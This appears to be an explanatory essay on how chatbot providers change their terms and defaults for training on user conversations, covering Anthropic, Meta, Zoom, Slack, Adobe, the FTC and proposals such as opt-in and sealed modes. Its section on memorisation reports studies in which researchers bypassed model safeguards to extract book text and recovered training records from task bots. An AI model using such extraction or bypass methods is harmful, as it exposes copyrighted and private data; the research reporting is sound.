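An amendment clause lets a provider change the contract without a new signature from the customer. This is practical because a company with millions of users can't negotiate with each of them whenever it adds a feature. Consumer terms often treat continued use as acceptance of a new version once the provider posts it, so a user who objects has to stop using the service.

Anthropic used this method in its consumer terms effective 3 February 2024, but gave businesses more protection in its commercial terms effective 1 May 2024. It has since replaced both versions.

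| | Consumer terms (3 February 2024) | Business terms (1 May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When a change binds the customer | On continued use after Anthropic posts the new terms or gives notice | 30 days after Anthropic posts the new terms or gives notice |
| Changes prompted by new law | No special rule | Immediately |
| Effect on the past | No rule | "Changes will not apply retroactively" |
| Any other amendment | No rule | Both parties must sign |

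Anthropic's consumer terms gave Claude Pro subscribers a right to 30 days' notice before a price rise, but set no notice period for other changes, including changes to how Anthropic could use their conversations.

The business terms also had weaknesses. The 30 days could start when Anthropic posted the new version on its website, even if the customer never saw it. Anthropic could also update the ban on training, so a business on those standard terms could count on the ban for only 30 days ahead. The business did have a good argument that the ban would continue to protect content it had already submitted.

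Courts do not always enforce changes made this way. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a US appeals court held that a phone company could not bind a customer to new terms it had posted online without telling him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. EU law treats a clause as potentially unfair if it lets a business change a consumer contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms listed some reasons for changes, such as new features, security and preventing abuse, but only as examples.

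### Contracts that freeze the terms

A large customer can negotiate a contract that attaches a dated copy of the terms and requires both parties to sign any change. The provider's later updates then apply only to other customers, though this arrangement can still fail in several ways.

A contract that fixes one version of the terms may still refer to other documents that can change. For example, Anthropic's May 2024 business terms incorporated a usage policy that Anthropic could update on its own. An administrator may also click "accept" on a new version of the terms in the dashboard, so the signed contract should include a clause giving it priority over anything staff accept online.

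A freeze also lasts only as long as the contract. Under the May 2024 terms, Anthropic could end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. If a negotiated contract kept that right, Anthropic could make the customer choose between accepting new terms and losing the service. A fixed term without that right would prevent this until renewal, when the provider could propose the new terms again.

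The provider's promises about content it already has should still apply after the contract ends. In the May 2024 terms, confidentiality survived termination, as did any provision that had to survive "to fulfill its essential purpose". That should include a ban on training, which would have little purpose if it lapsed the day the customer left.

### Anthropic's change of default in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic, unlike most large chatbot providers, promised consumers that it would not train on their private conversations, except for feedback and flagged chats. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would start training on them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. The ban on training on business customers' content remained in place for Claude for Work, Claude for Government,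 Claude for Education and the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

New users chose a setting when they signed up, while existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's accountancy institute (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch labelled "Help improve Claude", which Anthropic had preset to "On". Users could click "Not now" to postpone the decision, but after the deadline they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. The new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted early.

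Anthropic moved the deadline for users from 28 September to 8 October, the date on which the current consumer terms took effect. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reported the earlier deadline on the day of the announcement, and *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (Goldfarb, 2025), a law firm's note to clients, still gave it on 17 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives the later deadline, but the page is still dated 28 August and does not show that the deadline changed.

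Anthropic limited the change to "new or resumed chats and coding sessions". It did not train on conversations that a user never reopened, or on any that she deleted before Anthropic used them. Suppose the tenant asked Claude about her damp flat on 20 August, accepted the new terms with the switch on, and added a question to the same chat on 1 September. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, a news report from the time, warned that "all bets are off" once a user continues an old conversation. The tenant's chat now counts as resumed, and Anthropic's wording does not separate the new message from the earlier ones, so the August messages, which she wrote under a promise of no training, appear to become available for training too.

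As with rated answers, including the context makes practical sense because Claude's answer on 1 September depends on what the tenant wrote in August. Anthropic could have excluded resumed chats, or warned users when they reopened one.

Anthropic also extended how long it keeps the chats of people who allow training, from 30 days to five years. The longer period applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day default in an earlier round of changes, according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

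### Anthropic's reasons and the case against the pop-up

Anthropic's main reasons were that conversations would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate. It also said that five-year retention would help with both, and that the company filters or obscures sensitive data.

The safety reason supports collecting some ordinary chats for safety work, but not necessarily using them to make Claude better at coding. Anthropic could already train on flagged chats, but these are a poor sample for improving a detector. They include harmless conversations that the detector flagged by mistake, but none of the harmful ones that it missed. To find those, Anthropic needs conversations that the detector did not flag.

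When Loizos asked Anthropic what had prompted the change, the company referred her to its announcement. The announcement does not mention competition, although Wheeler notes that the change brought Anthropic into line with other large providers.

Critics objected more to how Anthropic asked for permission to train than to the training itself. The pop-up asked users both to accept a contract and to allow training, but its prominent button was for accepting the contract. A user in a hurry could click "Accept" and agree to both without noticing the switch that controlled training. ICAI describes the button as one that "opts you in", and the news report likewise treats clicking it as the start of training. Neither description is strictly accurate, because a user could turn the switch off before accepting. Hurried users probably confused the two choices too, since people writing about the pop-up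 did.

In Anthropic's defence, it asked every active user to choose, gave them more than a month to answer and let them change their minds later. Under its 2024 amendment clause, it could have posted the new terms and treated continued use of Claude as acceptance, but most users would have learned much less that way.

Presetting the switch to allow training is harder to defend. Companies normally need a default because many people never make a choice, but Anthropic required everyone to choose before they could continue. It could have offered two equal buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse it, with neither preselected. Since nobody could skip the question for good, presetting the switch mainly got more people to say yes.

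The preset also affects the legal basis for training in Europe. Anthropic wrote of "giving users the choice to allow" training, which sounds like a request for consent, but leaving a preset switch on would not be valid consent under the GDPR. Wheeler reports that Anthropic relied instead, in its privacy policy, on its "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". Such a broad interest may be hard to weigh against the privacy of one person's conversation.

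### Meta's commercial terms in October 2026

In October 2026, Meta tried to give itself more rights over businesses' material, the reverse of how terms for businesses usually change. The new terms would have covered content on a business's website, not conversations with a chatbot. They would have applied to companies that run pages, buy advertisements or send marketing messages on Facebook and Meta's other platforms.

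Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the main clauses from reports by The Verge and Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. Under these clauses, account holders would authorise Meta to use automated software to collect content from web pages associated with their products or services, and to create "test credentials" for access. Meta could then use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Meta's general terms list "AI at Meta" as one of those products.

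If the letting agency advertised flats on Facebook, Meta could have collected its listings, photographs and advice pages, and used them to train a chatbot that answers tenants' questions. The agency could not opt out. Meta told businesses to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes" if they disagreed.

The clause also covered pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. Read literally, this could include another company's article that someone had linked to on the agency's page. The agency could not give Meta permission to copy a website it did not own, so that part of the clause might have had little effect in court.

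Nieman Lab published its first report on 15 October, two weeks before the terms were due to take effect. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the clause "clearly represents permission" to train AI on news publishers' content. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin compared the clause to tying, in which a company makes customers accept something they don't want in order to get something they do. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, was unsure whether a court would enforce the clause but advised publishers to assume that it would.

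Meta replied that it was only consolidating wording from several existing documents and that its use of web crawlers would not change. According to The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale to use in advertisements and recommendations. Meta also pointed out that website owners could still use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

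On 16 October, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to its "advertising and business products". Bot Mutiny, following The Verge, dates the change to 17 October and treats the whole sentence as removed. But *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's follow-up, which found that Meta had removed only that word from the list and that lawyers still read the terms as allowing broad collection.

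Deleting "train" achieves little if "develop" and "improve" remain, because both can cover training. A publisher could argue that Meta gave up the right to train when it removed the word in response to protests. Meta could answer that it was only clarifying a clause that was never about training. The limit on products was the more useful concession because it appeared to exclude Meta's general chatbot, though it might not exclude AI advertising features, such as a tool that writes ads.

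The dispute continued after the deletion. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly acknowledged that it needed it. That does not necessarily follow, because companies often seek consent to avoid an argument they expect to win. On 28 October, a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and a Brazilian court also blocked them.

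Two days later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. CMA (2026) expressed concern that businesses would have no choice over whether or how Meta used their content, including for its AI features. The authority has not decided whether Meta broke the law, and it first has to establish that Meta holds a dominant position in a UK market.

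Meta had already moved the start date to 20 November. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta took down the proposed terms on 5 November and put the whole update on hold. The existing terms remain in effect. Meta has promised to consult industry groups and could still return with a new version.

Contract law would have given a small advertiser little help here. Treating continued use as agreement presumes that the customer can go elsewhere, and a business that finds most of its customers through Facebook and Instagram may not be able to. Competition law can take that dependence into account. Organised publishers, several courts and a regulator all played a part in stopping the change, and dispersed chatbot users would find it much harder to apply the same pressure.

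### Zoom, Slack and Adobe

Three earlier disputes also began when customers read broad wording as permission to train AI.

In August 2023, users noticed that Zoom had changed its terms that spring to give itself wide rights to use customer content for machine learning. Zoom first added a promise not to train its AI on audio, video or chats without consent. Within days it replaced this with a stricter promise not to use such content to train its own AI models or anyone else's. *Your Shadow Training Set* (Tokmakov, 2025), a lawyer's guide for businesses, lists the same policy two years later.

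Slack, the workplace messaging service, faced a similar reaction in 2024. Its privacy principles described analysing customers' messages and files to develop machine-learning models, and companies had to email Slack to opt out. Slack responded mainly by changing its explanation, distinguishing older kinds of machine learning, such as those used to rank search results, from generative AI. It said that it did not train generative models on customer data. By April 2025, according to Tokmakov, Slack also stated that the older kinds used de-identified, aggregated data and did not access the content of messages.

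In June 2024, Adobe showed users a pop-up requiring them to accept updated terms before they could continue using programs such as Photoshop. Many designers read the wording about accessing and using their content as permission to train image generators on their unpublished work. Adobe denied this and rewrote the terms that month to promise not to train generative AI on customers' content, except for work submitted to Adobe Stock, the company's image marketplace.

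All three companies said customers had misunderstood them, and no proof emerged during the disputes that any of them had trained generative models on private content. Customers still benefited, because Zoom and Adobe wrote their assurances into their contracts. A company that has done this must change its terms again before it can act differently, and people are more likely to notice.

### Data collected under an earlier promise

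When a provider changes its default, it may already hold years of conversations. Whether it can train on them depends first on how it words the change. Anthropic's announcement excluded old chats unless users resumed them. By contrast, a new clause that permits the company to use "your content", read literally, covers everything still in the account.

A promise that changes will not apply "retroactively", like the one in Anthropic's 2024 business terms, can still be read in two ways. Suppose the agency sends its letters through the API in March, and the provider drops its ban on training in June. If the provider trains on the March letters in July, it could argue that this is a new use under the new terms. The agency would reply that the ban applied to the letters when it sent them. The agency's reading is better, because the provider's would treat any training after the change as a new use,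 and the promise would then protect almost nothing.

The agency does not have to rely on that argument if it acts in time. Anthropic's May 2024 terms required it to destroy confidential information, including customer content, promptly when the customer asked. Copies in automatic backups were exempt but stayed confidential. A business that disliked an update could have used the 30 days to demand that Anthropic destroy its content. A consumer can similarly delete old chats before accepting new terms. In both cases, a short retention period helps because it leaves the provider with less old data.

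In the EU, purpose limitation still applies to stored personal data even if a new contract clause permits a new use, and the company has to inform people before that use starts.

### The Federal Trade Commission on changed terms

US federal law has no general rule about changing a privacy policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a law from 1914, since amended, that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company may be acting deceptively if it breaks a published promise about data, and unfairly if it rewrites the promise afterwards.

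The FTC first applied this reasoning to a changed privacy policy in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. The FTC said the company began renting the information to marketers in 2003, including children's age ranges and genders. According to the FTC, a couple of months later it revised the policy to allow this and kept renting information it had collected under the old one.

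The FTC treated the first rentals as deceptive and applying the new policy to old data as unfair. Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply future material changes to data it already held unless customers opted in. It could still change its policy for new data with proper notice.

In 2023 the agency brought a similar case against the genetic-testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene. It alleged that the company had widened its rights to share customers' genetic data, including data it had already collected, without properly notifying them or getting their consent. The company paid $75,000 to settle.

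FTC staff applied this reasoning to AI in a February 2024 blog post. They warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They objected to hiding the change and applying it to data people had already provided under different terms, not to every change of default.

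By that standard, most of Anthropic's 2025 change looks acceptable, since the company announced it and did not apply it to dormant chats. Resumed chats are doubtful because they contain messages written under the earlier promise, and a switch the company preset to "On" is not the active choice that the Gateway settlement required. Anthropic could respond that the user chose to reopen the chat after seeing the new terms. That argument has some force if the user understood what reopening it would do.

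How firmly the FTC would apply the 2024 warning in 2026 is uncertain. Staff guidance does not bind companies or the agency, and the FTC's leadership changed in January 2025. That July, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr case was about fake reviews, not changed terms, so it does not show that the agency has abandoned the Gateway principle. That principle is also much older than the AI guidance and came from a Commission with a Republican chair. The agency's readiness to bring a case against an AI company is more likely to have changed than the principle itself.

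A binding rule gives children's data firmer protection. An online service that has a parent's consent to collect information from a child under 13 must get consent again before materially changing how it uses that information. For adults, state attorneys general can bring cases under their states' consumer-protection laws, whether or not the FTC acts.

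## Why the defaults differ, and whether that is justified

If a letting agency on a business plan and its tenant on a consumer plan type the same facts about a damp flat into ChatGPT, OpenAI will by default train only on what the tenant typed. The content is the same, so the explanation must lie in what the customers owe to other people, what they can demand and how they pay.

### Why businesses get the promise

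Many businesses could not use a chatbot whose provider trained on their content. A hospital has duties under health privacy law, a law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and a European company needs a legal basis before it lets a vendor reuse its customers' data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* that concerns about the reuse of chat data led many organisations, from medicine to journalism, to adopt open models instead of commercial chatbots to protect client data or their own secrets.

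OpenAI's treatment of its largest customers also supports this explanation. It doesn't offer Enterprise customers the setting that lets other API customers share their prompts and responses with OpenAI. The company would be unlikely to turn away useful data unless it thought its promise not to train on their content was worth more.

Bargaining power explains less of the difference. Large customers can negotiate their terms, but a hobbyist with an API key usually gets terms that bar training on their content without negotiating anything. The type of account is also only a rough guide to who handles confidential information. A lawyer who works alone and pays for Claude Pro owes her clients confidentiality but still gets the consumer default.

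### Why providers want consumer conversations

OpenAI says that shared content helps its models become more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it changed its default in 2025, and added that its safety systems would flag fewer harmless conversations. There is good evidence, such as Cursor's results with its coding assistant, that live use can improve a model. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that it can also make one worse.

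However, this reason applies to business conversations as much as to consumer ones. A model would probably learn as much about drafting from the agency's letters as from the tenant's. But businesses would refuse or go elsewhere, while few individuals seem to change the setting. That may well explain the two defaults, but it doesn't justify them. Justifying them would require showing that individuals agree to the training, get something in return, and face little risk from it.

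### Whether individuals consent

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine privacy and security controls. They then surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. They showed each participant four of the controls and asked how each control would change their willingness to use a chatbot and their sense of protection.

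Of the participants who saw the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations, compared with 46% for the control that deletes a conversation. Some of the other 86% may have been happy to share their chats, so the low figure does not by itself prove a lack of consent. But the most common concern in the written answers about the opt-out was confusion over how training works. One participant did not know whether their information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Someone who is unsure about that has not agreed to train everyone's chatbot just by not opting out.

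The opt-out also reassured people the least of the nine controls. Its odds of a higher rating for protection were about a quarter of those for deletion. Kwesi and colleagues found that the opt-out alerted many participants to a use of their chats they had not thought of. They write that people felt least protected when this control was present, which slightly overstates the result, because their model compares the controls with one another and not with having no control.

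Other evidence on understanding supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) only suggests that many users may not know about training or the opt-out.

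None of this evidence measures the effect of the default. Kwesi and colleagues did not assign some people to an opt-in and others to an opt-out, so their survey cannot show how many would agree if a provider asked them. Anthropic's pop-up required users to choose, but the switch was already on, so those who left it on would include both people who agreed and people who clicked through in a hurry.

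Tran and colleagues gave 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone received their conversations for a stated purpose, and asked them to rate how appropriate this was on a 100-point scale. Compared with scenarios in which someone had asked for consent in advance, those in which the user had only been informed scored almost the same, and those in which nobody had told the user scored about four points lower. This favours the providers, because it suggests that clear notice might satisfy many people without an opt-in. But the average score across all scenarios was only 37.6, and the scenarios involved sharing chats with another organisation, which people may judge differently from a provider's own training.

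### What individuals get in return

Running a chatbot costs money, and free users could be said to provide their data in exchange for the service. People do not reject that trade outright. When Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would give access to their chatbot history for a premium subscription worth $200 a month, the average answer was 61 out of 100, slightly on the willing side. The average for email was 25. Opinions on chat history varied widely, though, and few providers offer anything close to $200 a month for it.

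The idea that users pay for the service with their data fits the actual plans badly. Anthropic's change of default covered its paid Pro and Max plans as well as the free one, and OpenAI also trains by default on chats from paid personal plans. If data were a payment, these subscribers would be paying twice. Free users can also opt out of training and keep the service, so even their data are less like a payment than a donation that the company collects unless they object.

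Advertising and the rules for Google's Gemini API are both tied more closely to payment. According to Christakis, OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for US adults on its Free and Go plans only. The Gemini API has different rules for paid and unpaid use.

Individuals benefit when the model improves, but so does everyone else. The letting agency uses a model that consumers' conversations have helped to improve, but contributes none of its own conversations. Providers could answer that businesses contribute through their fees, but that argument is weaker for consumers who also pay for a personal plan than for those who use the service for free.

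### How sensitive personal conversations are

The two defaults would be easier to defend if businesses had more sensitive conversations than individuals. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants considered these conversations more sensitive than the contents of emails, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Almost half had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

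Sensitivity alone does not justify giving individuals the weaker default. A company's unreleased design may be worth millions, far more than most personal chats. But a company can sometimes limit the damage from a leak by filing a patent sooner or changing a supplier, while a person whose employer learns of her depression has no similar remedy. Businesses also have lawyers to read the terms and administrators to check the settings, which most individuals lack.

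### The risk that a model repeats a conversation

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to other users. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on. These are averages for particular models and test methods. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

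The most striking recent test used books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and tried to get them to continue it. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

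| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the team's experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, though Claude produced two of the books almost whole. Christakis cites what appears to be this study as confirmation that memorisation is more than a theoretical concern for chatbot users. The study does show that safeguards in commercial products can fail. But the researchers chose mostly books that another model was already known to have memorised, and copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the internet. A tenant's letter, by contrast, probably appears in a training set only once, and a stranger trying to extract it would not know how it begins.

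*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined data closer to user conversations. The researchers studied models fine-tuned to handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. These bots keep a structured record of each request, with details such as a name, a time and a phone number. The researchers tried to recover these records from the model and measured precision, the share of recovered items that came from the training data.

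Precision reached 26% for full records and 67% for single details when the attack started without any part of a record. When the researchers supplied part of a record, precision rose to more than 70% for full records and 100% for single details. These are best cases, and the attack needs the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which some services hide.

Zhang and colleagues could not recover what users had typed, because the bots learned to produce the records and replies, not the users' messages. Messages may be similarly hard to recover from a chatbot that learns only from the answers. That would protect the tenant only partly, since the chatbot's draft letter to her landlord repeats her name and complaint. Even her own messages may not be protected, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats the memorisation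 of personal details that appear only in a model's inputs as a real risk.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that de-identifying data, for example by removing names, reduces leaks from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily eliminate them. A model that cannot recite the original text may still reveal a fact from it in answer to an ordinary question. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence a model, sometimes protects better, but *Unintended Memorization* reports that it is unstable and likely to make the model less useful.

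The risk can also be overstated. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce a piece of training text without having memorised it. To prove memorisation, researchers need to compare the result with similar text that the model never saw.

None of these studies looked for users' conversations in a commercial chatbot, so nobody can reliably estimate the tenant's risk. It is probably very small for any one conversation, but even a very small risk can affect many people across a whole service. Kwesi and colleagues report that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If a stranger could extract a private detail about one in a million of them, that would affect more than 800 people.

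The risk is also uneven. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models that tested an attack for finding out whose data the models had been trained on. The attack barely beat chance overall but worked almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. If the same is true of chatbots, a person with a rare illness or an unusual dispute could face a risk well above the average.

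### What OpenAI pays developers for their data

OpenAI gives some API customers free usage if they share their prompts and responses, so the value of that usage is a visible price for their consent. OpenAI introduced the programme in December 2024 and planned to end it on 30 April 2025, but its *Good News! Extended* announced that the programme would continue.

OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, as it stood on 6 September 2026, sets out the terms. An eligible organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Accounts in OpenAI's two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. Only the organisation's owner can opt in, and only if the offer appears in the account's settings. The free tokens do not cover tool use or fine-tuned models. If a request would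 take the day's total over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before ending the programme.

The newest eligible models were GPT-5.6 Sol in the larger group and GPT-5.6 Terra in the smaller. In OpenAI's price list of 31 October 2026, Sol costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Terra costs $2 and $12. If s is the share of tokens that are output, the full daily allowance is worth

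(4 + 16s) + 10 × (2 + 10s) = 24 + 116s dollars.

| Share of output | Sol, 1 million tokens | Terra, 10 million tokens | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $20 | $24 |
| A quarter | $8 | $45 | $53 |
| All | $20 | $120 | $140 |

If a quarter of the tokens were output, a developer who used the whole allowance every day would save about $19,000 a year, or about $4,800 in the lowest tiers. Sol's price is promotional, and OpenAI guaranteed it only until 21 November. At the earlier price of $5 for input and $30 for output, which *Sol now costs over 20% less* lists, the middle figure would be about $56 a day.

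The offer may be worth much less in practice. The newer GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI's API price list of 27 September. Neither was on the September list of eligible models. A developer who could do the same work with them would pay about $6 a day, so sharing data would save only $6 or so a day.

The $53 figure works out at just under $5 per million tokens. If the tenant's whole conversation ran to 2,000 tokens, it would be worth about one cent at that rate. This is not the market value of consumer chats, because OpenAI also gains loyal developers from the offer, and free tokens cost it less than their list price. But the programme shows that OpenAI can ask first and offer something in return, which it does not do for the people who use ChatGPT.

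Developers also get a warning that many consumers never see. OpenAI tells them not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, and they confirm that they have permission to share the rest. But the developer of a diary app gets the free tokens for sharing content that the app's users wrote.

### Opt-in for everyone

Providers could give consumers the business default. An opt-in would remove most of the doubt about consent, and Anthropic's earlier policy suggests that a company can build leading models without training on most consumer chats.

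The main objection to requiring consent is that few people would bother to give it, and those who did might not be typical. A model could then improve at what enthusiasts ask for but not at what other people need. The case for using ordinary conversations is stronger for safety systems, but providers could meet that need with a narrow exception that has its own time limit.

Requiring users to choose, with no option preselected, would reduce the effect of inertia. But they would still have to understand the question, and a provider could keep asking until they agreed.

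### A protected mode for sensitive chats

Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health and mental wellbeing. The provider would not use these conversations for training or advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff see them only in exceptional cases. Unlike a temporary chat, the mode could remember earlier conversations in a separate profile that the user controls. Christakis argues that the technology exists, citing Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot see or keep the data.

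A sealed mode is hard to apply because people mix subjects within a conversation. The tenant starts with a question about a notice period and mentions her asthma ten messages later. If she has to choose the mode in advance, she will often fail to turn it on. If software turns it on for her, the provider must first analyse her chat for sensitive details. A sealed mode might also make training on everything outside it seem more acceptable.

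Trust is another obstacle. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, about one participant in six believed that no control offered real protection. Christakis accepts that someone independent would have to verify the mode, and suggests options from voluntary standards to certification by regulators. Without such checks, the label could lead people to confide more even if the provider's exceptions were as wide as before.

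### Payment for data

Of the participants who understood the training opt-out, 24 objected to companies profiting from their emotional disclosures. One disliked "giving out valuable data for free". A provider could offer a discount to subscribers who allow training. OpenAI has done something similar by charging half price to use one fine-tuned model when the customer shares data.

At one cent per conversation, most people would earn very little. Higher payments would attract junk, since anyone could use another chatbot to generate conversations to sell. They would also put the most pressure on people who need the money, and the tenant would be selling details about her landlord and her doctor along with her own. A simpler version would limit training by default to free plans. Subscribers would then no longer provide data by default on top of their fee, but people would have to pay to get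 privacy by default.

### Standard disclosure labels

Every provider could show the same short notice beside the chat box, stating whether the provider trains on conversations, whether people may read them, and how long the provider keeps them. Google already warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis recommends a standard notice about human review, and separate controls for training, product analytics and safety instead of one switch for "improvement".

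Limited evidence suggests that well-timed information changes behaviour. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants in a small study said that a privacy panel inside the chat made them think more about privacy or become more careful. But they had just spent a session removing private data from prompts, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

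Labels also leave the default unchanged and make users responsible for avoiding its consequences. A person who needs advice about an illness cannot follow a warning to leave out medical details and still get useful help. A label would work better alongside another of Christakis's recommendations, that clicking a rating button should never override an opt-out. Providers could easily adopt that by asking, when the user clicks, whether they may use the conversation.
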